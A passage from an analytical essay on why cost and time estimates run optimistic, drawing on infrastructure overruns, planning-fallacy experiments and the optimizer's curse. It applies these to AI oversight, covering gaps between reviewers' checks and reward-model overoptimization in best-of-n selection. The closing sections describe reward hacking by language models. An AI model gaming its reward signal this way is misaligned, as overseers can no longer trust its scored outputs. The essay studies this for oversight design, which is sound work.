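Swedish estimates did follow that course. Eliasson compared each project's estimated cost when it first appeared in the national plan with its estimate when it was ready to build. The changes peaked near zero, with a long upper tail. Costs rose for about 70 per cent of projects, and the average change was an increase of almost 60 per cent, but three-quarters of all projects stayed below 50 per cent. Eliasson thinks this suggests that early estimates reflect a project's most likely cost, not its average or median cost.

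If so, a poor calculation method could explain part of the rise even though the late estimates were nearly right, because skew causes little error once costs are fairly certain.

The ten-part example doesn't reproduce the Swedish pattern, in which overruns peak near zero, if the parts are independent. High and low costs partly cancel, so the total most often lands near £140 million. The most common overrun would be around 40 per cent, and hardly any project would come in on its estimate. A peak near zero is more likely if the parts' costs rise and fall together, or if planners in effect priced a typical project as a whole. It could also appear if planners left many early estimates unrevised.

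Ordinary skew doesn't fully explain the Swedish tail either. A lognormal distribution that peaked at no change and had a median rise of 20 per cent would have an average rise of about 31 per cent, roughly half what Eliasson found. Projects that grew into something much larger than planned probably explain part of the difference.

Data in the UK government's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) are similarly lopsided. Among 5,303 IT projects, the median overrun was zero and only four in ten cost more than estimated. The mean overrun was still 42 per cent, even though the analysts left out the top and bottom 5 per cent when calculating it. For 355 rail projects, the median was 19 per cent and the mean 30 per cent, close to what a lognormal distribution peaking at zero overrun would give.

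The consultants who compiled these figures accept that conventional methods get the median or most likely cost about right. They name optimism bias as one of the main explanations for the remaining large overruns. Optimism bias may well contribute, but estimators who priced typical projects accurately would also have produced much the same record.

### Parts that nobody listed

A part missing from the list adds nothing to the total, but its real cost is above zero, so leaving it out always makes the total too low. An estimator can also count a part twice, which makes the total too high, and NASA names both mistakes as weaknesses of estimating by parts. A careful reader can find a duplicate by checking the list, but finding a missing part requires knowing something that isn't on it. Psychologists have run experiments on how well people notice such gaps.

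GAO requires the costs under each heading to add up to the heading's total, but a list with a missing item still passes that test. GAO and NASA therefore rely on standard lists drawn up in advance. GAO's list includes items that are easy to forget when thinking about an aircraft or a ship, such as training, spare parts, technical manuals and system tests. NASA requires a standard breakdown for every space flight project, and its estimators look for omissions and duplicates before they calculate the final total.

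Even if each part of a project has a good list of costs, some costs may be missing from all the lists. The US Department of Energy had detailed breakdowns for two plants it was building to dispose of weapons-grade plutonium, but none for the programme as a whole. GAO concluded that officials couldn't be sure the programme's estimate covered every cost. The department had already forecast cost increases of nearly $3 billion for the two plants, though GAO did not attribute any particular share of the increases to missing items.

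Planners can also list a cost but forget that it is uncertain. For a programme to build up to three polar icebreakers, the US Navy modelled how much design and construction costs might vary, but treated the estimates for the remaining phases, about 75 per cent of the lifetime cost, as exact.

Estimators usually add a contingency for whatever they have missed. The consultants' report for the UK government gives 10 per cent of the estimate as a common figure and criticises it as arbitrary. In the ten-part example, adding 10 per cent would raise the estimate to £110 million, which is still £35.5 million below the average cost even if the list of parts is complete. The US Census Bureau added 10 per cent, or $829 million, to its estimate for the last three years of work on the 2020 census, and its officials couldn't justify the percentage when GAO examined it.

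### Costs that arise between parts

Suppose one contractor builds the eighteen tram platforms and another supplies the trams, and the tram floors turn out to be four centimetres higher than the platforms. Both contractors have delivered what the estimator priced, but somebody now has to rebuild the platforms, which neither price included.

Some of this work is predictable, and GAO lists it separately as "integration, assembly, test, and checkout". For the drones, it accounts for $2.1 million of the $77 million. NASA points out that even free equipment from another government agency usually costs something to integrate and test.

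A separate line in the estimate doesn't cover a change in one part that forces a change in another. GAO gives the example of an aircraft whose wing gets longer during design and then needs a larger engine. The total can then be too low even if the estimator priced the original engine well. NASA notes that an analyst who builds an estimate from parts has to program such links in, because simply adding up the parts ignores them. According to its handbook, projects most often need their reserve money during integration and testing, and between the preliminary and critical design reviews, when engineers are still working out the details.

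Splitting a project more finely could make this problem worse. Ten parts form 45 possible pairs, and a hundred parts form 4,950. In most pairs the two parts don't interact, but a finer split still creates more connections for the estimator to overlook.

### Parts that go wrong together

A shortage of welders raises the cost of track, bridges and stations at the same time. This correlation doesn't change the average total, but it makes savings on one part less likely to offset overruns on another.

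Each of the ten parts in the lognormal example has a standard deviation of about £7.75 million. If the parts are independent, the variance of the total (the square of its standard deviation) is 10 times the variance of one part. If every pair of parts has a correlation of 0.5, the 45 pairs add another 45 times the variance of one part, so the variance of the total is 55 times that of one part. This raises the total's standard deviation from about £25 million to about £58 million.

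| Total for the ten parts (approximate) | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | £145.5 million | £145.5 million |
| Standard deviation | £25 million | £58 million |
| Chance of costing £100 million or less | Under 2% | 21% |
| Budget with an 80% chance of being enough | £165 million | £186 million |

When the parts are correlated, the low estimate comes true about one time in five, so a planner who relies on it will have some successes to point to, but the failures are also larger.

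Ignoring correlation makes a detailed estimate look more certain than it is. Suppose the estimator divides each of the ten parts into ten smaller ones, gives each the same relative uncertainty as before, and treats all 100 as independent. Her calculated standard deviation for the total falls from £25 million to about £8 million, although she has learned nothing new about the project. Koellner (2023) warns that estimators can easily understate uncertainty if the breakdown is too detailed or they don't allow enough for correlation.

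Estimators rarely have data on how strongly each pair of costs is related, and Smart (2014) says the profession still struggles to choose suitable correlations. GAO's guide cites a handbook from the Defense Department and NASA that recommends a default correlation of 0.3, while academic papers have suggested values from 0.25 to 0.63. Even at 0.3, the standard deviation in the ten-part example is about £47 million, nearly twice the figure for independent parts.

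The effect isn't always so large. When GAO added a correlation of 0.9 between the costs of related parts of the drone, the middle result rose from $2.611 billion to $2.612 billion, and the budget with an 80 per cent chance of being enough rose by only $24 million. Most of the uncertainty was in the software, so errors in different parts would have cancelled little even without the correlation.

GAO also describes a way to avoid setting a correlation for every pair of parts. Analysts list events that could raise costs, such as late or defective materials, and link each event to all the parts it would affect. In any simulated run where the event happens, the costs of those parts rise together. For the drones, this method put the 80 per cent budget at $3.08 billion, compared with $2.79 billion when analysts only gave each part a range. Only part of the increase comes from correlation, because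 the analysts also had to consider specific things that could go wrong.

### Comparable parts and comparable projects

The estimator's past examples are all of parts, such as a kilometre of track or a station. The final cost of a finished tram line also includes the items its planners forgot, the platforms that crews had to rebuild, and the year when all prices rose together. If the track crew spent two months waiting for the cable crew and the accountants recorded the delay under management, the cost of that delay is included in the cost per kilometre of the finished line but not in the price of track.

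An estimate based on comparable finished projects covers omitted parts and interfaces without anyone having to name them. It corrects for skew only if it averages several projects, including any that cost far more than the rest, because a single past project is more likely than not to have cost less than average. The spread of costs across finished projects also reflects how the costs of their parts rose and fell together.

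Estimating from whole projects also has difficulties. NASA, which calls this the analogy method, notes that a suitable past project can be hard to find, that the estimate may rest on a single project, and that the method becomes harder to defend the more the estimator has to adjust the figures. Its handbook recommends analogy for early designs, estimating by parts for mature projects, and a second method to cross-check any estimate.

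Eliasson wants agencies to check their estimates against the actual costs of particular elements and against the cost of a whole kilometre of railway or tunnel. He says they do this far less than they should, largely because they seldom collect comparable data.

### Yes-or-no checks

The assistants checking an AI system's research report return pass or fail verdicts, which have no long upper tail. The £45.5 million gap in the example depends on adding up quantities, so it would have a direct counterpart here only if the overseer added up something like the expected number of errors in each chapter.

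A reader can still make the related mistake of concluding that a whole document is sound because each chapter probably is. If ten chapters are independent and each is 90 per cent likely to be sound, the chance that all ten are sound is only 35 per cent.

Correlation doesn't require quantities, since assistants can share a blind spot. How much this matters depends on how the overseer combines their verdicts.

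Omitting parts causes almost the same problem in AI oversight as in estimation. If the rule is to accept a report when every check passes, omitting a check has the same effect as passing it.

Dividing a review among assistants can also miss errors at the interfaces between the parts. Suppose the research data use a blank cell to mean that a measurement is missing, while the code reads blanks as zero. The assistant who checks the data finds no errors, and the one who reruns the code finds that it works as written. Both are right, but the report's averages are wrong. Another assistant could check whether the code and the data fit together, but only if someone thinks to ask for it.

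## What experiments show about estimating in parts

Psychologists have compared estimates of a whole job with estimates built from its parts, a comparison missing from the infrastructure records. The jobs they studied were much smaller, such as formatting a document, buying Christmas presents or writing a computer program. In most of these experiments, the estimates built from parts were higher than the estimates of the whole, whereas they would have been lower if splitting a job made people optimistic.

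Experiments have tested two ways of splitting a job. In unpacking, people list or read the parts of a job and then give a single estimate for all of it. In segmentation, they estimate each part separately and add up the results, as the tram estimator does.

### The planning fallacy

Kahneman and Tversky described the planning fallacy in 1979. People who commit it expect their own project to go as planned, even though they know that most similar projects have run late.

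The study of late student theses mentioned earlier comes from *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994). The 37 students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half finished by even that date. Predicted and actual times had a correlation of 0.77, so students who expected to take longer generally did. Their error was mainly that they predicted dates that were too early.

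In a second study, about 100 students predicted when they would finish everyday jobs such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle. They predicted that their academic projects would take 5.8 days on average, but the projects took 10.7. The students felt 74 per cent certain of meeting these predictions, but met only 37 per cent of them.

Buehler and colleagues then recorded students thinking aloud as they made predictions. Plans for doing the work made up 71 per cent of their thoughts, past experiences 7 per cent, and possible problems 3 per cent. This is the inside view described earlier, but the recordings alone don't show that it caused the optimism, because students who finished on time were not significantly more likely to have mentioned the past. A later experiment gives better evidence, because the optimism disappeared when the researchers told students to connect relevant past experiences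 with their predictions.

The planning fallacy disappeared when students made predictions about someone else. They expected to finish their own assignments 1.3 days earlier than they did, while observers predicted dates 1.7 days too late. An overseer judging an AI system's work is in the observer's position, so the planning fallacy gives little reason to expect her to be optimistic.

Observers aren't always more cautious, though. People predicted their own time to build a computer stand about as accurately as they predicted the average person's. In a study of voicemail, experienced users were even more optimistic than novices about how long novices would need. People who are experienced at a task may have forgotten what makes it hard, and expert overseers could have the same problem.

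Optimism about time isn't universal either. Simon Handley, a psychologist at the University of Plymouth, and his colleagues found in laboratory experiments that people mostly overestimated how long tasks would take. They underestimated only when a longer task followed a much shorter one.

One reason for the difference may be that laboratory tasks have few interruptions. A student's thesis can be late because the chapters took more work than expected, or because she caught flu and spent a week on another course. Dividing the thesis into chapters might improve her estimate of the working hours, but a list of chapters doesn't include time lost to interruptions. Most experiments on splitting test estimates of working time, so they provide less evidence about the missed completion dates that made the planning fallacy famous.

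### Listing the parts first

Justin Kruger and Matt Evans proposed in 2004 that people underestimate complex jobs because they don't think through all the parts. They asked people how many days their Christmas shopping would take. Those who first listed everyone they had to buy for gave higher estimates. Kruger and Evans found the same effect with other jobs, including formatting a document and getting ready for a date.

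A different experiment on Christmas shopping had the opposite result. The online essay *Planning Fallacy* recounts that Buehler's group asked some people to describe exactly when, where and how they would do their shopping. These people expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups actually finished about three days before.

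These results are compatible. Listing relatives and writing a detailed plan both break the job down, but only the list draws attention to things that could make it longer. It reminds the shopper of presents she had forgotten, so she adds work to her estimate. A detailed plan describes the shopping going smoothly and leaves out problems such as a closed shop.

Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas (2014), in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, showed that the choice of parts can push an estimate up or down. They asked 152 students at the University of Trento how long it would take to format a plain dictionary entry to match a printed one. Students given no further details estimated 8.5 minutes on average. The average was 6.2 minutes among students told that the same job included italics and boldface, and 12.7 minutes among those told instead that it included special phonetic characters.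 After the researchers adjusted for differences in computer skills, the decrease was statistically significant but the increase was not.

It also mattered which step was mentioned. Another 101 students estimated how long they would need to get ready for a date after jogging. Their average estimate was 58 minutes when no step was mentioned, 74 when the question included taking off their jogging clothes, and 49 when it included putting on their chosen clothes. Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people imagine the steps after the one mentioned more fully than the steps before it, so mentioning the first step makes them think through nearly the whole job.

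In a third study, the question named parts that people would have thought of anyway, such as taking a shower. The researchers found no significant effect and concluded that naming typical parts doesn't change estimates. That conclusion is a little strong, because the study had only 125 participants and both groups who read about a part gave higher average estimates (58 and 65 minutes) than the group who didn't (49). Nobody carried out the tasks in any of the three studies, so the results show how estimates changed but not whether they became more accurate.

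Several other researchers found a weaker effect or none. Byram (1997) found that breaking a task into parts had no effect on time predictions. Huang (2021) asked online workers to break down a to-do list and found no significant reduction in the planning fallacy. Moher (2012), in *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions*, reports five studies in which unpacking had less effect on predictions for tasks in the distant future, apparently because people think about those tasks more abstractly. Carney (2023) reports in a conference poster that unpacking raised estimates only when people faced aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance events rather than a lack of knowledge.

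Moher's result is discouraging for large projects such as railways, where early estimates cover work that may be ten years away. Planners are most likely to overlook steps at that stage, and listing the steps they can think of may do little to make their estimates more realistic.

Checklists drawn up in advance look more promising than lists people make for themselves. In one set of software projects, estimates averaged 10 per cent too low when estimators used a checklist and 38 per cent too low when they didn't. Teams that use checklists may also be more careful in other ways, so the checklist may not explain the whole difference. Even so, the result supports the standard lists that GAO and NASA use.

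### Timing each part and adding up

Forsyth and Burt (2008) tested the tram estimator's method more directly. In one experiment, two groups predicted the time for six small office tasks, such as delivering letters and proofreading. One group gave a single figure for the first three tasks and separate figures for the last three, and the other group did the reverse. The researchers could compare a single estimate for three tasks with separate estimates for the same tasks.

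The sums of the separate estimates were 9 and 10 per cent too high, while the combined estimates were 2 and 5 per cent too high. In another experiment, where people tended to underestimate, the combined estimates were 13 and 26 per cent too low, but one sum was almost exactly right and the other was 8 per cent too low.

Splitting a task into parts raised the time estimates in both experiments, but it improved accuracy only in the one where people had been too optimistic. Splitting is therefore a crude correction, because it raises the estimate whether or not the original was too low.

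*Unpacking, summing and anchoring in retrospective time estimation* (Roy, Burns and Radzevick, 2019) reports a similar gap when people estimated time that had already passed. Its 381 online participants listened to a song and a news report and filled in a questionnaire. They then estimated how long each had lasted and how long the whole study had taken. Although they gave all four estimates in a row, the sum of the three parts was too high and the estimate for the whole study was too low, by about the same proportion.

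These people weren't planning anything, so they had no future steps to forget. Roy and colleagues point out that people tend to overestimate short durations and underestimate long ones, so dividing a long job into short pieces makes overestimates more likely. Someone who starts by overestimating a short piece may also anchor on that figure and give higher estimates for everything else.

If this is why summed estimates come out higher, the benefit won't carry over to AI oversight. An assistant who reports whether a citation is correct isn't estimating a duration, so splitting the review into smaller checks wouldn't make her verdicts stricter in the same way. Splitting would help only if it raised faults that nobody would otherwise have considered.

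### Software estimates

Software companies often have to choose between estimating a project as a whole (top-down) and adding up estimates of its activities (bottom-up). Connolly and Dean (1997), in *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks*, asked advanced programming students to predict how long they would take to write particular programs, both as a whole and by subtask. Estimating by subtask improved accuracy in only one of the two experiments.

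The students also gave ranges for how long the work might take, and these were far too narrow. Almost half the actual times fell outside the students' 1st to 99th percentile ranges, where only about 2 per cent should have fallen. Neither splitting the work nor training in estimation made a difference. The ranges improved when the researchers used a procedure that encouraged generous upper and lower limits. In the cost simulations described earlier, then, dividing a project into more parts won't correct ranges that are too narrow for each part.

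For *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort* (2004), Magne Jørgensen paid a consultancy in Norway to provide seven teams, each with a project manager and one or two developers. They estimated two real projects that had taken the company 1,340 and 766 hours. Each team estimated one project as a whole and the other in parts, so Jørgensen could compare both methods on both projects.

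| Project and method | Average size of error | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,340 hours, in parts (4 teams) | 23% | 5% too high |
| 1,340 hours, as a whole (3 teams) | 45% | 5% too high |
| 766 hours, in parts (3 teams) | 31% | 30% too high |
| 766 hours, as a whole (4 teams) | 55% | 55% too high |

On the larger project, both methods gave nearly the same average estimate, but individual estimates were about half as far off when teams worked in parts. Splitting seems to have reduced noise without making the teams more optimistic or pessimistic. On the smaller project, splitting lowered the average estimate, the opposite of its effect on office tasks. This improved accuracy because the teams that estimated the project as a whole had guessed much too high.

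These averages come from only seven teams, so they are uncertain. The teams were also more used to estimating in parts, and they had 90 minutes to do that but only 60 to estimate a whole project. Jørgensen cites an earlier study by Moløkken in which software professionals who added up estimates of the parts were more optimistic than those who estimated the whole. That is the clearest result supporting the premise that splitting causes optimism, and Connolly and Dean's mixed results don't settle it.

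Recordings of the teams' discussions help explain when each method works. Teams estimating in parts spent about half their discussion working out what the software had to do, compared with under a third for teams estimating the whole. But the teams estimating in parts hardly ever mentioned earlier work. One team multiplied 14 hours by eight screens to get 112 hours, then settled on 100 without giving a reason. Its total for the project was still within 1 per cent of the true figure.

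Teams estimating the whole spent 19 per cent of their discussion looking for similar past projects, mostly without success. Only two teams remembered similar projects and how long they had taken, and each missed by 12 per cent. One other estimate of a whole project missed by 25 per cent, and the remaining four missed by between 60 and 109 per cent. Someone who estimates a project as a whole can take the outside view only if she has similar past projects to compare it with, and is mostly guessing otherwise.

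### Quantities that people barely know

Splitting has also helped people estimate quantities they know little about. For example, you may not know how many car tyres your country buys each year, but you could estimate the number of cars, multiply by four, and divide by the number of years a tyre lasts. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) gave 151 people estimation problems, either whole or broken into parts like this. The people who worked through the parts were more accurate, especially on problems they knew little about.

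In later experiments with 280 people, MacGregor and Armstrong found that splitting improved estimates of extreme and uncertain quantities but often made other estimates worse. For example, someone who already knows roughly how many tyres the country buys can lose accuracy by replacing that knowledge with three guesses. MacGregor's 2001 review therefore recommends splitting when uncertainty is high.

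These experiments measured the size of people's errors, and a method can make errors smaller without removing a tendency to guess too low. Multiplying estimates also compounds a shared bias. If each of three factors is 10 per cent too low, their product is 27 per cent too low, whereas a sum would be only 10 per cent too low.

### Naming what could go wrong

Support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, explains how descriptions affect judgements of probability. In their account, people judge a description of an event by how much evidence for it comes to mind, which the theory calls its support. The judged probability of A rather than B is the support for A divided by the support for both:

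P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The support for a description depends on its wording. "The report contains a serious error" has less support than "the report contains a mistake in the data, a bug in the code, a false citation or some other serious error", although the two descriptions cover the same cases. The longer description brings to mind faults the reader might have overlooked and makes the others more vivid.

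Suppose a reviewer's support for "the report is sound" is 8 and her support for "the report is flawed" is 2. She will put the chance of a flaw at 2 out of 10, or 20 per cent. If naming the faults raises her support for a flaw to 3.5, the chance becomes 3.5 out of 11.5, or about 30 per cent, so splitting the question would make her less optimistic.

In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students put the chance that a person's death was due to natural causes at 58 per cent on average. When other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73 per cent. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32 to 53 per cent. These increases can't both be corrections, because every death is either natural or unnatural and the new totals add up to 126 per cent.

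The direction of the effect therefore depends on what the list contains. The theory predicts that a reviewer will become more suspicious of a report after considering all the ways it could be wrong, and more confident in it after considering all the reasons it might be right. Asking for a list of a system's safeguards could produce a quite different judgement of that system than asking for a list of its possible failures.

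Listing possible failures can also make failure seem less likely. Hadjichristidis and colleagues describe an experiment by Sloman and others in which people judged the chance that someone had died of disease. Their estimates fell when the question spelled out "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease". The researchers explain this by saying that people concentrate on the examples and give too little thought to the rest. If the examples are relatively unlikely, as cirrhosis is compared with cancer or heart attacks, the whole category seems less likely. Similarly, a checklist of minor formatting errors could make a reviewer less worried about serious errors.

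Support theory also doesn't help with faults that nobody lists. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied these with fault trees, diagrams that divide the possible causes of a failure into branches. Their main example was a car that won't start. The full tree had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, mischief and "all other problems". When people divided the failures among the branches, they put an average of 8 per cent under "all other problems".

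Another group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems". Based on the first group's answers, that category's share should have risen to 47 per cent, but it rose only to 14 per cent. Professional mechanics also gave too little weight to the missing branches.

Some of this may reflect reasonable guesses about the categories. A driver who sees no branch for the starting system might count a dead starter as a battery problem, and someone given a diagram by a researcher might assume it includes the main causes. But an overseer who receives ten completed checks on a research report may assume, for the same reason, that whoever chose them covered the main risks.

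Together, these experiments suggest that a list makes people pay more attention to the faults it includes but does little to alert them to the ones it omits. Asking "what else could be wrong?" at the end won't reliably solve this, since the fault tree's last branch was in effect that question. A better precaution would be to have someone draw up a second list without seeing the first, then check it for serious faults that the first list missed.

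### The advice against adding up

Advice on avoiding the planning fallacy often combines two recommendations, to look at how long similar jobs took and not to add up estimates of sub-tasks. The evidence for the two differs. Looking at past jobs removed the optimism in Buehler's experiment, and the two software teams who remembered how long similar projects had taken were among the most accurate. But without such a record, people who don't add up sub-tasks usually have to guess about the whole, and that guess has often been worse than the sum.

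Splitting an estimate into parts is most useful when people would otherwise forget large parts of the work or know more about the parts than about the whole. It does harm when it replaces good knowledge of the total, when people were already overestimating, or when the parts describe a plan in which everything goes smoothly. An estimator who has a list of parts and a record of past totals can use each to check the other. If her parts add up to 800 hours and similar projects took 1,200, she should find out what accounts for the other 400 before trusting the lower figure.

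The experiments therefore mainly support people's judgement, rather than estimating by parts, as the cause of optimism in the second premise. Moløkken's study and the detailed shopping plans show that working through a job in pieces can increase optimism, but more of the experiments found that it raised estimates or left them about the same. All of these experiments tested people, mostly on small tasks, so they can't rule out a different effect in large projects or in AI models. But they make it hard to argue that amplified oversight must be optimistic simply because it splits questions up.

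## How choosing the best-looking option produces optimism

An estimate can also turn out too optimistic because the option was chosen for its high estimate. Suppose the council has ten possible tram lines and an honest estimate of what each is worth. Some of the estimates are too high and others too low. The line with the highest estimate is probably a good one, but its estimate is probably too high, since an overestimate would have helped it come first. If the council builds that line, it will usually be worth less than expected, even though nobody was biased.

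In auctions, this selection effect is called the winner's curse, because the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that it applies to any decision made by ranking uncertain estimates.

### The best of ten

Suppose the true values of the ten lines come from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Each estimate is the true value plus an independent error with the same average and variance. The estimates then have a variance of 2, so their standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41.

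The largest of ten draws from a bell curve averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The estimates have a standard deviation of 1.41, so the best of ten averages 1.54 × 1.41, or 2.18. True values and errors contribute equally to the variation, so on average half of any estimate's distance from zero comes from the true value and half from error. The best-looking line is worth about 1.09 on average, and its estimate is about 1.09 too high. With 100 lines, the best estimate averages 3.55 and is about 1.8 too high.

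In general, if the true values have variance s² and the errors have variance e², the best-looking option is overrated on average by

κ × e² / √(s² + e²)

where κ is the average of the largest of n standard normal draws (1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred). Choosing by estimates is still worthwhile, since a line picked at random would be worth 0 on average.

The effect is smaller when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options whose estimates had errors with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the chosen option fell short of its estimate by 0.85 when the options were equally good, 0.54 when their true values were one unit apart, and 0.21 when they were two units apart. These figures come from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007). The original paper gave the last two as 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error.

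### Shrinking the estimates

In the tram example, the council can remove the effect by halving every estimate. The best one falls from 2.18 to 1.09, which is what the line is worth on average. The general rule is to move each estimate towards the average of the candidates, m:

shrunk estimate = m + s² / (s² + e²) × (estimate − m)

Each shrunk estimate is the average true value of all the options that look equally good, so choosing the option with the highest shrunk estimate no longer leads to disappointment on average.

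If every estimate is equally noisy, shrinking them keeps the ranking the same and only lowers what the council expects from its choice. If some are noisier than others, shrinking can change the choice. Suppose line A is estimated at 2.5 with an error variance of 4, and line B at 1.5 with an error variance of 0.25. If the true values have a variance of 1, A shrinks to 0.5 and B to 1.2, so B is the better choice.

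To shrink correctly, the council must know the average and spread of the true values and the size of the errors. The estimates alone give only the sum of the two variances, so the council can't tell from them whether the lines differ a lot or the estimators make large errors. Businesses that test product changes on random groups of customers have an advantage because they can measure the changes they reject as well as those they launch, whereas a transport ministry never finds out what its rejected railways would have cost. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) applies shrinkage to such customer tests.

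Shrinkage also can't remove an error that all the options share. If every estimate is one unit too high, the average that the council shrinks them towards is also one unit too high.

### 461 Swedish projects

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) applied this idea to the dispute over infrastructure in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*. In their model, each project has a true payoff that planners can't see and a forecast with random error. The forecasts are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero across all the candidate projects. A government is more likely to build projects with higher forecasts, but other considerations can also influence its choice.

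In a model where a government builds only the projects whose forecast payoff passes a threshold, the forecasts for those projects are too high on average. A stricter threshold makes this bias larger. Among completed projects, the overestimate should be largest for those with the lowest actual payoff. The chosen projects are still better on average than the full set of candidates.

Eliasson and Fosgerau's first result needs a stronger assumption than they state. If planners had already shrunk their forecasts by the right amount, the errors would still average zero across all candidates, but the chosen projects wouldn't fall short of their forecasts on average. The result holds if forecasts are right on average for projects of any given true value, as the unshrunk estimates are in the tram example. Eliasson and Fosgerau therefore go too far in saying that the bias is bound to arise whenever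 forecasts influence decisions.

A simulation tested how large the effect could be, using the 461 road and rail projects that competed for a place in Sweden's transport plan for 2010–2021. It treated the recorded costs and benefits as the true ones, added random errors to create forecasts, and selected the 100 projects with the highest forecast ratio of benefits to costs. When the errors had a standard deviation of about 30 per cent, the selected projects cost on average about 15 per cent more than forecast, and their benefits were overestimated by a similar amount. With errors of 50 per cent, both figures rose to around 30 per cent.

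In another simulation, they copied the list ten times, set the errors at 40 per cent and chose the best tenth. Costs were underestimated by almost 40 per cent. For comparison, they cite a review of 21 studies of real projects in which average overruns ranged from 0 to 50 per cent.

The simulations used real projects with invented errors, so they show what effect selection could have but don't measure its actual effect in Sweden. The recorded figures were themselves estimates, and their errors probably made the projects look more different from one another than they were, which would make the simulated effect too small.

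Eliasson and Fosgerau reply to Flyvbjerg that honest errors can average zero across all candidate projects and still lean toward underestimating cost among the projects that get built, the only ones with a final cost. Overruns alone therefore don't show that planners were deluded or lying. Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that there is other evidence of deception, and write that "while we can refute the argument of Flyvbjerg, we cannot refute his conclusion".

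### How much selection it would take

Selection can't explain every overrun, however. Eliasson and Fosgerau count cost estimates as unbiased if the ratio of actual to estimated cost averages one across all candidates. If estimates are unbiased in this sense and a government approves half the candidates, the average ratio for approved projects can't exceed two, even if the rejected projects would have cost nothing. In general, if it approves a share p, selection alone can produce an average overrun of at most 1/p − 1. For a government that approved four-fifths of its candidates, that limit would be 25 per cent, which is less than the 28 per cent average overrun in Flyvbjerg's 258 projects.

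That limit is generous. A more realistic test is to assume bell-shaped errors in the logarithm of cost and calculate how closely the underestimate of a project's cost must correlate with the score that decides its approval. The correlation is 0 if cost estimates don't affect the choice and 1 if errors in them alone determine it.

| Typical error in cost estimates | Correlation needed for a 28% overrun if 100 of 461 are approved | Correlation needed if half are approved |
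|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.96 | Impossible |
| 30% | 0.64 | Impossible |
| 50% | 0.39 | 0.72 |

In the Swedish simulations, the correlation is roughly 0.35 to 0.4, even though the forecasts alone decided which projects went ahead. Errors in benefits and real differences between projects also affect the ranking, which keeps the correlation from being higher. Selection could therefore account for the whole 28 per cent overrun if cost estimates were typically off by about half and the government built only a fifth of its candidates, strictly in order of their forecasts. If political considerations halved the correlation, the overrun would be about 14 per cent.

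Estimates of a vague early plan may well miss by half, but governments don't always choose projects by forecasts. Eliasson and Fosgerau cite three studies in which costs and benefits influenced the choice and two that found little or no influence. They argue that cost nearly always matters because money is scarce, and that officials discard many ideas before anyone publishes an estimate. This is reasonable, but nobody has measured how much of the error in those early estimates carries over into the published figures.

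The evidence on benefits is harder to reconcile with strong selection. Choosing projects by their ratio of benefits to costs should also make benefits fall short of forecasts. They did on the railways Flyvbjerg studied, but traffic on the roads he studied exceeded the forecasts, and the Swedish roads Chapman studied returned far more than planners had expected. Either selection was weak for these road projects or the original benefit forecasts were too cautious.

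Selection fits the timing of the Swedish overruns, since early estimates influence which projects enter the plan, while the later, more accurate ones have almost no effect on which projects are chosen. Selection is therefore likely part of the reason for the early overruns, though probably not all of it.

### Picking the best-scored output

Choosing between options based on uncertain scores is enough to produce the selection effect. The effect doesn't depend on splitting a question into parts or on a planner's hopes and motives, so an AI judge with no stake in the work can produce it too.

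Researchers call the AI version of this effect overoptimization. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied it by optimising a model's answers against the scores of a learned reward model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes how they compared those scores with the scores of a second reward model that played no part in the optimisation. They did this both for training and for best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gap between the two models' scores grew predictably as optimisation became stronger.

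Public rankings of AI models are a mild case, because the options are fixed and the tests are fairly long. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) examined a ranking of 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. They estimated that the two leaders, tied at 79.2 per cent, were overrated by 0.9 points. That is small, but seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller. To estimate the effect of luck from the results alone, they repeatedly drew random samples of the tasks and ranked the models again. This method can't detect faults in the tasks.

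Choosing among answers to the same prompt is harder than comparing answers to different prompts. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference ratings across all the answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, because much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts. Picking the top-scored answer gave 21 per cent of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have given. An overseer who used the overall correlation to decide how much to shrink the scores would therefore shrink them too little.

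With real reward models, having more options can make the chosen one worse on average, which never happens in the bell-curve example. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, generated up to 512 answers per question with a small language model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of the top-scored answers peaked at 79.3 per cent and then fell to 71.5 per cent with all 512. On a harder set of reasoning problems, accuracy fell from 17.3 to 1.7 per cent.

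A fall like this can happen if the judge makes its worst errors on the answers it scores highest. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) identifies errors on high-scoring answers as the main source of overoptimization. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain conditions, the true quality of best-of-n answers either moves steadily in one direction as n grows or reverses direction exactly once. They call the rise and fall inevitable, but their theorem also allows steady improvement.

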